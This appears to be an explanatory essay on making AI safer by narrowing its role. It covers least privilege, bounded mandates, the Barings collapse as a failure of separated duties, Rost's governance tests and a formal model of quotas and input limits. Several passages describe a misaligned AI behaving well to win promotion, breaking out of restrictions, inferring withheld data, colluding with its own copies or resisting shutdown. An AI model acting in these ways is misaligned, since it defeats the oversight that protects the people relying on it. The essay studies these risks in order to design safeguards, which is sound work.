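# Limiting an AI's role instead of raising the trustworthiness it must have

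## Why the trust an AI needs depends on its role

One way to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system safer is to restrict what it has the power to do. The more familiar way is to train it to be honest, careful and obedient, then test whether the training worked. Both affect how far people can rely on an AI in a given job, which has become a pressing question with the spread of agents, AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions with tools to complete a task. When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person still decides whether to follow it, but an agent with access to a company's email and bank account can send messages and move money itself.

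An AI's role is the set of tasks people give it and the authority it has to carry them out. Authority is what it can do or decide without anyone else's consent. Trustworthiness is how reliably an AI or a person avoids misusing that authority, including when misuse would go unnoticed. A bank clerk and a finance minister may be equally trustworthy, but a lapse that costs a few hundred pounds when the clerk commits it could perhaps ruin a currency when the minister does.

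### The human-expert standard

People often judge whether an advanced AI is trustworthy enough by comparing it with a good human expert. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, an essay on handing safety research to AI, proposes training AIs to report their findings as faithfully as top human experts do, and accepts a little sycophancy. This standard is attractive because nobody has to define perfect conduct. Hospitals and courts already rely on fallible experts, and an AI that replaced an expert and behaved no worse would leave the risk roughly unchanged.

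But much of what makes an expert safe to rely on is external pressure. A surgeon who operates drunk can lose their licence and their house. The Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* makes this point in criticizing Anthropic, the AI company whose "constitution" describes how its model Claude should behave and compares Claude with a human professional. The series argues that Claude gets a professional's discretion without a licence that could be revoked or liability for bad decisions. An AI could have exactly the same character as a good surgeon and still be less safe to rely on, because no threat of penalties would restrain it on a bad day.

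A deeper difficulty is that an AI's role may be larger than any a human has held. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes what is probably the largest role under discussion. AIs would do virtually all the work of developing their own successors, manage outside dangers and make the strategic decisions, and they might run more than thirty times faster than people. Nobody knows how a good human expert would behave in that position, and the record of rulers without rivals is not encouraging. In an older article from the University of Cambridge, the writer calls humans "far from reliably human-friendly" and concludes that superintelligent machines would have to be ethically as well as cognitively superhuman.

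Many writers on AI risk hold that slightly wrong values, when a powerful enough system optimises for them, lead to a world that is worthless by human standards. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that the usual reasons for believing this apply to people too, so small differences between one person's values and another's should lead to the same disaster. Whether or not the theory is right, people have so far got along without having identical values, because none of them has had the power to optimise the world for anything.

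So the human-expert standard is fairly definite for jobs that human experts hold, but means very little for jobs that no human could hold. One response, the Cambridge writer's, is to demand better-than-human virtue. The other is to limit the AI's role until the trustworthiness it already has is enough. People limit one another's roles this way all the time. A shopkeeper, for example, keeps little cash in the till and counts it at closing time, so she doesn't need a perfectly honest cashier.

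### Three ways to make a role smaller

Least privilege is the security principle that each user or program gets only the permissions its present task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists it among eight principles for designing protection into shared computers, and states that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder, who wrote the paper, argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They also argued that fewer privileged programs would interact, so improper uses would arise less often, and that there would be fewer programs to audit when somebody suspected misuse.

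Their everyday example is an airline. A reservation agent can make bookings and can cancel them for passengers the agent can name. A boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for the flights that agent handles. The airline may deny the reservation agent that power so that a police request for a list goes to the right level of management. This restriction has little to do with the reservation agent's honesty, because an honest agent who wants to be helpful would hand the list over.

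Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to list what a user may do and refuse everything else by default, a rule that matters for anyone defining an AI's role. If the designer forgets to list a permission, someone who is wrongly refused will complain, but a forgotten prohibition wrongly lets someone in, and normal use may never reveal the mistake.

A bounded mandate is an assignment with stated limits on its goal, resources, duration and permitted actions. Someone who moves abroad might sign a paper authorising a friend to sell one named car, for at least £4,000, before the end of June. The friend cannot sell the furniture, or sell the car in July. Permissions alone would not set these limits. A neighbour who waters the plants needs a key to the flat, but the same key would let them in to hold a party, so the limit on what they do there has to come from the assignment.

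Limits on duration can reduce an AI's incentive to seize power, because doing so takes time to bring benefits and therefore mainly appeals to a system with long-term goals. Carlsmith accepts that companies will want AIs that work towards results over years, but sees no strong commercial reason to build ones that optimise for the indefinite future. He also expects AIs with short horizons to be useful for plenty of work, including monitoring other systems for suspicious behaviour.

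Division of authority means splitting a power among several holders so that none can complete a harmful act alone. For example, some safe-deposit boxes open only with both the bank's key and the customer's. Saltzer and Schroeder call this separation of privilege and credit the computer scientist R. Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973. They note that once different people or programs hold the two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to cause the harm. Among employees, the practice is called separation of duties. If each of two key-holders has a 1 in 100 chance of abusing the box, and their failings are independent, the chance that both would is 1 in 10,000. The chance is higher if whatever leads one to abuse the box also makes the other more likely to.

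None of this is a guarantee. Saltzer and Schroeder present their principles as warnings that help show where a design needs closer review. They also report that penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems of the day all found ways to get information without authorisation.

### Limits outside the AI and limits in its disposition

A company can keep an agent from deleting its customer database by denying the agent's account permission to delete it. The database is then safe whatever the agent is inclined to do, provided the access controls work. If the company instead leaves the permission in place and instructs the agent never to use it, the database's safety depends on the agent following instructions.

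A developer can limit an agent's role through access control or by instruction, but only access control reduces the agent's authority. An instruction leaves the agent able to do as much damage as before and relies on it being trustworthy enough to hold back. Instructions take almost no effort to write, and an AI that understands their spirit can apply them to situations that no designer listed. But a developer who tells an AI to stay within its role still has to trust it to do so.

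Is it an easier thing? Carlsmith argues that it is. His opponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contends that present methods will produce AIs with a tangle of alien drives, that such AIs will most want a world worthless to humans, and that superintelligent ones will get it. Carlsmith grants a good deal of this for an AI that pursues long-term goals of its own with great power. Such a system has to have its goals almost exactly right, and humanlike goals with minor flaws would not do either. (By "human-like" he means motives built out of human concepts. A machine bent on making paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would qualify, so his essay is no defence of the human-expert standard.)

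An AI that follows instructions instead has to recognise and reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or taking power. Carlsmith compares this to classifying images. An image classifier can identify cats reliably even if it works in a way no human does and makes odd mistakes no human would make. Producing the most catlike image possible demands far more of its concept of a cat. He also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in a few strange cases. The difference could be ruinous if the AI were optimising the whole future for schmonesty, but if it only refuses to act unschmonestly, it may behave well in every case that actually comes up.

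The two kinds of limit also interact. Carlsmith breaks an AI's motives into four parts: how much it wants the power that misbehaviour would bring, how content it is with the best well-behaved option, how averse it is to the misbehaviour itself, and how much it minds failing. If an AI could take over easily and by many routes, fear of failure would no longer deter it, and even a faint wish for power may be enough to make it try. If most of those routes are closed, the same faint wish has to outweigh its contentment with behaving well, its aversion to misbehaviour and its fear of failing. External limits therefore lower the standard that an AI's dispositions must meet. Carlsmith expects this to help most with AIs of intermediate ability, which people can still confine to some degree.

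Carlsmith lists the weak points himself. An AI that wants a distant result and may not lie to get it will look for another objectionable route. If a prohibition has too little weight, the AI will override it, and if it has too much, the AI will become so anxious about breaking the rule that it is useless. Developers also cannot simply avoid long-range goals, because some customers will want an AI that makes them money for ten years. Carlsmith's main achievement is to find a gap in the pessimists' argument, since an AI could have strange motives without seizing power in the situations it meets. His case for optimism relies on the fairly good conduct of current models in new situations, which is some evidence about somewhat stronger models but not much about far stronger ones. He still calls it extremely dangerous to depend on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn power down.

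### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much difference a role can make. They are purely illustrative and measure nothing real.

Let *p* be the chance that an AI misuses its role over, say, a year. Let *L* be the loss that such misuse would cause, given what the role permits, and let *B* be the benefit of having the AI in the role. The role is acceptable if the expected loss is no greater than the benefit:

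*pL* ≤ *B*

Suppose a broad role brings a benefit of 5 and permits a loss of 1,000. It passes only if *p* is at most 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A narrow role brings a benefit of 3, because people must do the rest of the work, and permits a loss of 10. It passes with *p* as high as 3/10, or 30%. Suppose also that a good human expert would have a 1% chance of misusing either role. An AI that exactly meets the human-expert standard would then be well within the limit for the narrow role but at twice the limit for the broad one.

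Passing the test only shows that a role is no worse than doing without the AI. To choose between the roles, compare what each yields after expected losses. The narrow role is better when

3 − 10*p* > 5 − 1,000*p*

which simplifies to 990*p* > 2, or *p* above about 0.2%. An AI with a *p* of 0.3% would be acceptable in the broad role, with a net value of 2, and would still do more good in the narrow one, with a net value of 2.97. Below 0.2% the restriction is a waste. It gives up 2 units of benefit to prevent losses that are hardly ever going to happen.

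The company that chooses the role may face different figures. Suppose it collects the whole benefit but bears only a tenth of any loss, while customers and bystanders bear the rest. It then stands to lose 100 with the broad role and 1 with the narrow role, so it prefers the narrow role only when 99*p* > 2, or *p* is above about 2%. When *p* is between 0.2% and 2%, the company does better with the broad role even though the narrow one is better for society.

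| Chance of misuse | Society: broad role | Society: narrow role | Firm: broad role | Firm: narrow role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 | 2.99 | 4.9 | about 3 |
| 1% | −5 | 2.9 | 4 | 2.99 |
| 10% | −95 | 2 | −5 | 2.9 |

The middle row is troubling because, at 1%, the firm gains about one unit by choosing the broad role while society ends up nearly eight units worse off. This can happen even if nobody in the firm is reckless or mistaken about the odds. Making the firm pay for all the damage would remove the conflict, at least for losses small enough that the firm could pay them.

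Least privilege and a bounded mandate mainly reduce *L*, while dividing authority makes an attempt at misuse less likely to succeed. Telling the AI to stay within its role affects only *p*.

### What the example leaves out

The calculations assume that *p* stays the same when an AI changes roles. Carlsmith suggests that it may be higher in a broader role, much as power is said to corrupt, because better opportunities to gain power strengthen the incentive to take them, and a wider range of possible actions may expose how shallow an AI's good behaviour was. Suppose a firm tries an AI in the narrow role, finds that *p* is 0.1%, and promotes it on that basis. If *p* is actually 1% in the broad role, the firm has moved the AI from a role worth 2.99 to society into one worth −5. The AI's record could be clean throughout, and it would look the same if the AI had been behaving well in order to win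 promotion.

The loss of 10 also depends on the limits holding. Suppose an AI set on misuse has a 10% chance of breaking out of the narrow role and doing the broad role's damage. The average loss from misuse then rises from 10 to 109, and the highest acceptable *p* falls from 30% to under 3%. The chance of a breakout has to be estimated for an AI that is trying to break out, and ordinary operation provides little evidence about that. For some work, no one can put an upper bound on the loss, perhaps because the AI's output feeds into decisions whose effects spread too far to trace. Without an upper bound on *L*, no *p* above zero can be shown to pass the test.

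The trust an AI needs also depends on how many copies of it are in use. A thousand AIs in the narrow role, each with a *p* of 1%, would cause about ten incidents a year if they failed independently, for a total loss of around 100 against benefits of 3,000. But copies of one model share their flaws. If whatever makes one fail makes them all fail, there would be no incidents in most years, but on average one year in a hundred would bring a loss of 10,000, ten times what the single broad role could cause. The long-run average loss is the same in both cases, but a society that can recover from ten small failures may be unable to recover from a thousand at once. Shared flaws also undermine the two-key calculation, since a second key adds little when its holder is a copy of the first.

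Some objections do not fit the formula. The Integrity Institute draws a parallel with autonomous weapons, which people oppose partly because they think a machine should not decide to kill a person, however reliable it becomes. On that view, a machine should not have certain kinds of authority even if *p* is zero.

Finally, the benefits will change. If more capable AI raises the value of the broad role from 5 to 15 and changes nothing else, the point at which society should prefer the narrow role moves from 0.2% to about 1.2%, and the firm's moves from 2% to about 12%. Part of that shift is legitimate, since a restriction that gives up more benefit needs a stronger reason. But the range in which the firm and society disagree also grows about sixfold, from under 2 percentage points to nearly 11. Redwood Research expects pressure in this direction because it thinks it will become "increasingly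 uncompetitive" to avoid deferring to AIs on more and more decisions.

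## Human offices: Barings Bank and the separation of duties

Institutions had to cope with untrustworthy office-holders long before AI. In *Federalist 51* (1788), an essay supporting the proposed United States constitution, James Madison wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary", and that angels in office would need no controls. Since the new government would have to employ human beings, he proposed dividing power among departments and giving the people running each one the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. This check could work even if a senator defended the Senate's powers only out of vanity.

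Separation of duties is a simpler version of the idea. In a bank, it means the employee who makes a deal does not also record it or pay for it. This works without anyone being ambitious, since a clerk only needs to compare two sets of figures and report any difference. Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, lacked this check in its Singapore futures office and collapsed in February 1995.

### How Leeson hid the losses

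Nick Leeson joined Barings in London in 1989 as a settlements clerk, according to Kong's *Collapse of Barings*. He moved to Singapore in 1992 as an operations manager, qualified as a trader that summer and later became general manager. He ran both the front office, which made the trades, and the back office, which recorded them, checked them against the exchange's records and handled the payments.

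Barings had authorised Leeson to trade futures on the Nikkei 225, contracts whose value follows an index of Japanese shares. These contracts traded both in Osaka and on SIMEX, the Singapore exchange. When the prices differed, he could buy the cheaper contract, sell the more expensive one and collect the difference once the prices converged. Every purchase had a matching sale, so a fall in the index should have cost the bank almost nothing. But Leeson also bet, without permission, on which way the market would move, and he lost money from the start.

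Leeson put his losses in an error account, which trading firms keep for trades that do not match up so that someone can investigate them. The case study *Not Just One Man* describes how he used the account, numbered 88888, for his unauthorised trades and in July 1992 had a systems consultant remove it from the daily reports to London.

He also had to make the authorised business look profitable. SIMEX let a firm match a purchase by one of its accounts with a sale by another if it first offered the trade to everyone on the floor. Leeson made many such trades between 88888 and the accounts for his authorised business, then told the settlement staff to enter different prices in the office's books. On 20 January 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 6,984 contracts at a price of 18,950. The books showed an average price of 19,019, which moved 240 million yen of profit into the authorised account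 and left 88888 with an equal loss. Five of these trades over a week in January produced 2,245 million yen of false profit.

Finally, he needed cash, because exchanges demand a deposit, called margin, and ask for more as losses mount. Most of the money came from London, where managers generally believed they were lending it to clients. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that nobody had independently checked the requests. According to Hansard (1995), the parliamentary record, he said Barings was apparently lending clients more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million.

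The official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), compared the profits Leeson reported with his actual results. *Not Just One Man* reproduces the figures, shown here in millions of pounds.

| Period | Reported profit | Actual result | Total loss by end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 8.8 | −21 | 23 |
| 1994 | 28.5 | −185 | 208 |
| 1 January to 27 February 1995 | 18.6 | −619 | 827 |

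An earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January 1995 and Japanese shares fell. Leeson responded by buying more futures. He had also sold options that would make money only if the index stayed fairly still, which exposed the bank to unlimited losses. Closing all his positions brought the total loss to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The whole Barings group had recorded capital of about £350 million.

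### Why Barings let him keep both jobs

In August 1994, Barings' own auditors called Leeson's two jobs "an excessive concentration of powers", although they did not find the losses. They recommended that he stop supervising the back-office staff, signing cheques, signing off the SIMEX reconciliations and signing off the bank reconciliations. A regional manager assured them that Leeson would give up these duties immediately, but *Not Just One Man* records that he kept all four.

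The same auditors also thought the bank needed Leeson. The Independent's *Dutch clinch Barings deal* quotes their advice that Barings could maintain its profits by keeping him "as long as possible", since profits would decline faster if he left for a competitor. They accepted that he would have to remain active in both offices because the back office lacked experienced staff. Senior managers thought there was too little work in Singapore for a full-time treasury and risk manager.

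These were ordinary business reasons. At one point, Leeson's supposedly low-risk trading appeared to bring in more than 60 per cent of the revenue of Barings' worldwide derivatives operations, and his managers proposed a bonus of $720,000 for 1994. They never established how such a safe strategy could earn so much, or why larger rivals were not copying it. In terms of the earlier worked example, they were weighing a benefit *B* that did not exist, and they relied on figures from the man whose role they were assessing.

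More warnings came in January and February 1995. SIMEX sent a letter that named account 88888, reported a margin shortfall of about $116 million, and complained that nobody could explain the matter while Leeson was away. Leeson's local manager let him draft the reply. When external auditors asked about a missing $83 million, he gave them a false story backed by a doctored document. Treasury staff in London noticed that his requests for dollars usually split exactly in half between clients and the bank, which was very unlikely if the positions were real. The group treasurer distrusted the figures but attributed them to poor book-keeping.

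### The separation that was missing

Barings could probably have exposed the losses by giving the back office a manager who did not answer to Leeson. The bank already had separate settlement staff, but Leeson supervised them, and they altered prices when he told them to. An independent manager could have compared the prices in the office's books with those on the exchange. The prices would have differed on the first falsified trade, and tracing the missing money would have led to account 88888. The manager would not have needed to understand Leeson's trading strategy or judge his character.

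How the fraud ended supports this. On 23 February 1995, a settlements clerk on secondment from London asked Leeson about a discrepancy. Leeson said he had to visit his wife in hospital, left the office and fled the country that night. His colleagues found the account the next day. According to The Independent, inspectors in Singapore later observed that senior managers had missed the account for three years and then found it within hours of his disappearance.

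If Barings had made the change when its auditors recommended it, it would probably have lost less than the £208 million it had lost by the end of 1994. The Reserve Bank of Australia thinks Barings might have survived a loss of that size. The other three-quarters of the eventual £827 million loss came in the first eight weeks of 1995.

An outside audit could also have exposed the account. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand* (2003) summarises a High Court judgment from that year, which found that the Singapore office's earlier auditors would have uncovered the account if they had not negligently accepted a false date for a payment in 1992. But the judge also held that their normal procedures would catch unauthorised trading unless someone fraudulently adjusted the balances to zero. Outside auditors are poorly placed to catch a suspect who controls the records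 they rely on.

Separation of duties lets a bank depend less on its traders' honesty, but the case also shows that somebody else must then be diligent. Clarke had a point when he told MPs that "the arrangements are only as good as the people who carry them out", though they laughed. London held some information about account 88888 and never analysed it. An independent manager in Singapore who dismissed discrepancies would have been no more use than the treasury staff were.

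### How far the analogy holds for AI

A company could copy almost exactly the separation of duties that Barings lacked. It could let an AI agent propose trades but deny it access to the ledger, and have a separate program compare the ledger with the exchange's records. That would catch a false entry whatever the agent's motives. It might also cost less than it would have in 1994, when Barings thought an extra manager in Singapore would have too little to do. An AI trader cannot threaten to join a competitor, though a company making money from it may be just as reluctant to interfere.

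But people in offices face other restraints besides the formal ones, and some of these do not carry over well.

Punishment is the weakest. Leeson went to prison for fraud and forgery, and a court order took half of what he later earned from telling his story. The prospect of punishment didn't stop him, though it presumably stops many others. A developer can shut an AI down or retrain it, but this would deter the AI only if it cared about avoiding those things. An AI that cared a great deal would have a reason to resist its developer, so making AIs easier to punish could make them more dangerous. Making the company that deploys the AI pay for the damage, as discussed earlier, is more promising.

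Reputation partly carries over from human clerks to AI. A company could learn more from an AI model's record than from a person's, because it may be able to examine the model's conduct in a very large number of earlier tasks, while an employer usually knows a new clerk through a CV and a couple of references. But reputation is a less dependable restraint on an AI, because a clerk behaves well partly to protect a future career, and an AI may not want one.

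People act slowly, which gives checkers time. Leeson traded without authority for two and a half years, but checkers had less time to prevent the losses than that suggests, because the bank incurred a quarter of its eventual gross losses on a single day. At the speed Redwood Research imagines for AIs, eight weeks of work would take about two days, although Leeson's losses also depended on the market, which would not have fallen any faster for an AI. Designers can restore some of the delay by capping an agent's daily spending or holding large payments overnight. Barings set no limit on the total size of Leeson's positions, because it thought matched trades carried little risk.

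Recruiting accomplices is risky for people because anyone they approach might report them. Leeson largely avoided this problem because he was in charge. A clerk in his office invented a breakdown of the funding requests to match the total, and the inquiry could not establish whether Leeson had acted alone. An AI that needs a human colleague's approval has to persuade or deceive that person, who may still report it. If the colleague is a copy of the same AI, it may be inclined to cooperate from the start.

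Madison's mechanism is awkward to copy in an AI because it relied on officials who would fight to keep the powers of their office. An AI auditor with that disposition might also fight the people who wanted to replace it. The clerk's job of comparing records is a safer model, since it requires no attachment to the office.

### Six tests for a superintelligent office-holder

All of this assumes that the checkers can tell when something has gone wrong. Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government tacitly assume the same, because the people who govern have always had roughly the same kind of mind as those they govern. His April paper sets six tests for an artificial office-holder and treats a proposal as inadequate if the office-holder fails any of them.

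Rost applies the tests to what he calls bounded superintelligent authority, in which an AI far more capable than any person or institution holds power over one defined domain, such as checking treaty compliance. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must periodically renew it. Rost assumes the AI is at least trying to do its job, so his objections do not depend on it being malicious.

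| Test | What it asks | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it have a defensible right to govern? | Structural failure; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can people make it explain itself and face consequences? | In doubt; depends partly on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | In doubt; depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Structural failure; needs new political theory |
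| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure; better design might fix it |
| Resilience | Can the wider system cope if it breaks down? | Structural failure; better design might fix it |

The failure on legitimacy comes from the philosopher John Rawls's requirement that governments justify their power with reasons citizens can assess. Researchers may one day be able to read an AI's reasoning in full, but Rost worries that people still couldn't follow it, because an AI that reasoned only in ways humans can follow would lose the advantage it was appointed for. People could instead judge the AI by its results, but it might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it could shape the measures they used to judge it.

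Under the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of non-domination, people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. Governments usually deal with such power by restructuring oversight or replacing officials. Rost argues that these remedies do not solve the problem when the power comes from the gap in ability between the AI and people, because a legal right to overrule the AI is of little use to people who cannot exercise it effectively.

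Subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them well, fails because the AI's domain would tend to grow. Legislatures that saw it doing well would give it more work, each time by a proper vote. In a crisis it might exceed its mandate, and people would approve afterwards because it had helped. Many problems also have no clear boundaries, so the AI could always connect its own domain to the next one. Rost thinks independent courts or reviewers could enforce the limits of its domain, but that this would be hard.

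A single AI doing an essential job also fails on resilience because it is a single point of failure, and its intelligence does not help if its goals are faulty. Several AIs that checked one another might reduce this risk, but Rost's definition allows only one.

He adds that the tests stop working as separate safeguards if the overseers cannot judge an AI's performance at all. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on that ability, so they fail together. A central bank, by contrast, can be vague about its reasoning and still have to answer to legislators, who can change its leadership.

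Rost considers the objection that he has rigged the result by applying democratic standards to something he has defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions. These results show that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any AI fitting his definition could pass. His conclusion about legitimacy follows mostly from that definition, so the paper is more useful for explaining why the arrangement fails than for establishing that it does.

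### Governing roles and technical ones

Rost wrote his tests for AIs that govern, and they apply unevenly to an AI with a narrow technical job. Legitimacy is hardly an issue for a program that matches trades with payments, since nobody has to obey it. It matters when a technical output decides what happens to someone. Rost's example is COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict reoffending. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing, with warnings about its limitations, but not to let its scores determine the sentence. If a judge always followed the score, COMPAS would move from a technical role to a governing one even though the rules hadn't changed.

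Non-domination depends on what the AI could do if it tried. An AI that can only read a ledger and flag errors has little power over anyone, however clever it is, as long as its restrictions hold. Resilience depends on whether there is a substitute for the AI. A bank can go back to human clerks if its reconciliation software fails, provided it still employs some who know the work.

The failure on subsidiarity carries over most directly to AI. Leeson went from operations manager to trader to general manager, and his apparent success made Barings reluctant to take any of his duties away. A company whose AI does a small job well has the same reason to give it a larger one.

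Rost suggests that AI authority may be workable only in areas where people can judge the outcomes. This limit seems reasonable for technical work, and the Barings case shows that checking can take little skill. Someone less skilled than Leeson could have caught him by comparing two prices, but only because one of them came from the exchange, whose records he could not alter.

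## A formal model of restricting an AI that allocates treatment

Barings could have checked each of Leeson's trades against the exchange's records. A hospital that lets an AI choose who gets a risky treatment has no such record, because it never learns how the people left untreated would have responded. But it can count, and so limit, how many people the AI treats, and it can decide what the AI knows about them. *Friend or Foe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang (2026), works out how much protection these two limits give when nobody can tell whether the AI shares the hospital's aims. Its model uses the limits to derive what a narrow role gains and risks, both of which the earlier example with *p*, *L* and *B* assumed.

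### The players and their moves

The hospital, which Fudenberg and Liang call the designer, sorts its patients into groups, such as age bands. It knows each group's size and the share of the group that would benefit from treatment. Call this share the baseline rate, *b* (*p* in the paper). The hospital scores 1 for treating someone who benefits, −1 for treating someone who doesn't, and 0 for leaving someone untreated. Without an AI, it should therefore treat everyone in a group if *b* is above one half, and nobody otherwise.

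The hospital moves first and commits to two limits for each group. One is a quota, *r*, which fixes the share of the group that will get the treatment. Regulators already monitor such totals in hiring and lending because totals are easier to audit than individual decisions.

The other limit is on the AI's inputs, the further facts about patients that it may use, such as scans or genetic markers. The hospital doesn't know what these facts reveal about who benefits, but it chooses them so that they can never put a patient's chance of benefiting below a floor, τ (tau), or above a ceiling. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, the inputs might identify perfectly who benefits. If the floor and the ceiling both equal *b*, the inputs add nothing to what the hospital already knew. In practice, a hospital might ban some inputs or make them less precise, for example by replacing a date of birth with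 a decade.

"Nature", the game theorist's name for facts that no player controls, moves next and sets how the inputs actually relate to benefit, within the floor and the ceiling. The AI knows this relationship and chooses which patients fill the quota. An aligned AI chooses them to maximize the hospital's score, and a misaligned one to minimize it.

In the best case, the AI is aligned and the inputs turn out to be as helpful as the limits allow. In the worst case, the AI is misaligned and the inputs are as easy to abuse as the limits allow. The hospital chooses its limits to maximise

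η × (worst-case score) + (1 − η) × (best-case score)

where η (eta) is a number between 0 and 1. The June 2026 version of the paper treats η as a matter of how cautious the designer is. In the first version, from September 2025, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) note that the weight on the worst case can also be the probability that the AI is misaligned. On that reading, a hospital with an η of 0.4 thinks there is a 40% chance that the AI is working against it.

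### What a quota can do

Suppose the hospital has 900 patients aged 18 to 39, of whom 400 would benefit from treatment, and 1,000 patients over 75, of whom 100 would. The baseline rates of 4/9 and 1/10 come from an example in the paper, but the group sizes are invented. Both rates are below one half, so without an AI the hospital treats nobody and scores 0.

An AI with unrestricted inputs and no quota scores 500 if it is aligned. If it is misaligned, it treats the 500 younger and 900 older patients who gain nothing, and scores −1,400. With quotas of 400 younger and 100 older patients, a misaligned AI can score no lower than −500. An aligned AI can still treat everyone who would benefit and score 500, because the hospital knows exactly how many such patients are in each group.

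Cutting the quotas further loses as much if the AI is aligned as it saves if the AI is misaligned, because each place in a quota is worth 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. On average a place is worth 1 − 2η, so the hospital should keep all 500 places if η is below one half and abolish them all if it is above. Fudenberg and Liang prove that the same holds in groups where *b* is above one half, where the hospital would otherwise treat everyone and the AI in effect chooses whom to leave untreated. A quota limits how much harm a misaligned AI can do, but on its own it cannot improve the one-to-one ratio of possible gain to possible loss.

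### Why limiting the inputs helps

Lopsided input limits can improve that exchange. Suppose the hospital sets a floor of 1/3 for the younger group, leaves the ceiling at 1 and cuts the quota to 150. In the best case, the AI can use its inputs to identify 150 people who are certain to benefit. Another 250 of the remaining 750 would benefit, but the AI cannot tell which. An aligned AI treats the 150 and scores 150. A misaligned AI treats 150 of the others instead, but a third of them still benefit, so it gets 50 successes and 100 failures and scores −50. The hospital could therefore gain three times as much as it could lose.

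One example is a blood test that never gives a false positive but misses most of the people who would benefit from treatment. A positive result shows that someone would benefit, but a negative result doesn't show that someone wouldn't.

The hospital has no reason to lower the ceiling. A high ceiling lets an aligned AI find surer cases, so fewer places are needed to treat them and a misaligned AI has fewer places to waste. But because the group's average has to stay at 4/9, raising the floor puts more of the 400 among people the AI cannot single out, and an aligned AI will miss them.

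The algebra is short. With the ceiling at 1, the best quota is *r* = (*b* − τ)/(1 − τ), and the hospital's average score per member of the group is

*r* − 2η(*b* − τ)

The first term is the score with an aligned AI. The quantity *b* − τ is the share of the group that a misaligned AI would treat in vain, and the 2 is there because each of those treatments scores −1 instead of 1. Raising the floor slightly saves 2η for each unit of increase and costs (1 − *b*)/(1 − τ)², which grows as the floor rises. The best floor is where the two are equal:

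τ = 1 − √((1 − *b*)/2η)

For the younger group, this floor stays at 0 until η reaches about 28%. It is 1/6 when η is 40% and 1/3 when η is 62.5%. When η is 90%, the floor reaches the baseline rate of 4/9, the quota falls to zero, and the hospital stops using the AI for that group.

In the older group, the hospital should go from not restricting the AI to excluding it over a much narrower range of η. It should leave the AI's inputs unrestricted until η reaches 45% and shut the AI out once η passes about 56%. The floor τ can never exceed the baseline rate *b*, which is only 1/10 in this group, so even the strictest useful limit would let a misaligned AI choose patients of whom about nine in ten gain nothing. Each place in a quota is worth 1 − 2η(1 − τ) on average, which can be positive only if η is below 1/(2(1 − *b*)).

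Because the total score is the sum over groups, the hospital can decide how to use the AI in each group separately. As η rises, it first stops relying on the AI in the groups whose baseline rates are furthest from one half. In groups with baseline rates above one half, the limits are the reverse of those in groups below it. The hospital lets the AI learn who would certainly gain nothing, so that it can avoid treating them, but restricts what it can learn about who would certainly benefit, because a misaligned AI would withhold treatment from those people.

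### The designs compared

The table gives the combined score for both groups of patients. The looser design has a floor of 1/6 and a quota of 300 for the younger group, and unrestricted inputs and a quota of 100 for the older group. The tighter design has a floor of 1/3 and a quota of 150 for the younger group, and does not use the AI for the older group.

| Design | AI aligned | AI misaligned | Average, η = 20% | Average, η = 40% | Average, η = 62.5% |
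|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI without limits | 500 | −1,400 | 120 | −260 | −687.5 |
| Quotas only | 500 | −500 | 300 | 100 | −125 |
| Quotas and looser input limits | 400 | −300 | 260 | 120 | −37.5 |
| Quotas and tighter input limits | 150 | −50 | 110 | 70 | 25 |

Without limits, this AI is worth using only if the chance of misalignment is below about 26%. Quotas raise that threshold to 50%, and input limits raise it to 90% for the younger group. In this model, a smaller role lets the hospital use a much less trustworthy AI, but it also makes the AI much less useful. Under the tighter design, an aligned AI leaves untreated 350 of the 500 people it could have helped. At an η of 20%, input limits of either kind are a mistake.

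The input limits would fail without the quota. With a floor of 1/3 and no quota, a misaligned AI could treat all 750 of the less certain younger patients and score −250, and at an η of 62.5% the hospital would average −100 instead of 25. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies a person taking advice from an AI that is truthful with a known probability and otherwise hostile. It finds that if the question has only two possible answers, the person should ignore an adviser that is more likely to be hostile than truthful. The lack of a quota helps to explain this more pessimistic result, because a hostile adviser can give the same harmful recommendation any number of times. With more than two possible answers, advice can be worth having at much lower levels of trust.

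### What the results depend on

The hospital has to keep to its limits, because a quota doesn't restrict the AI if the hospital raises it whenever the AI makes a convincing case for more patients. The input limit may be harder to enforce, since a capable AI might infer the withheld facts from a patient's address or prescriptions. If a misaligned AI does this under the tighter design while the quota holds, it can give all 150 places to people who gain nothing, and the hospital's average at an η of 62.5% falls from 25 to −37.5. If the AI has more than a 40% chance of getting round the input limit, the hospital would do better without the AI.

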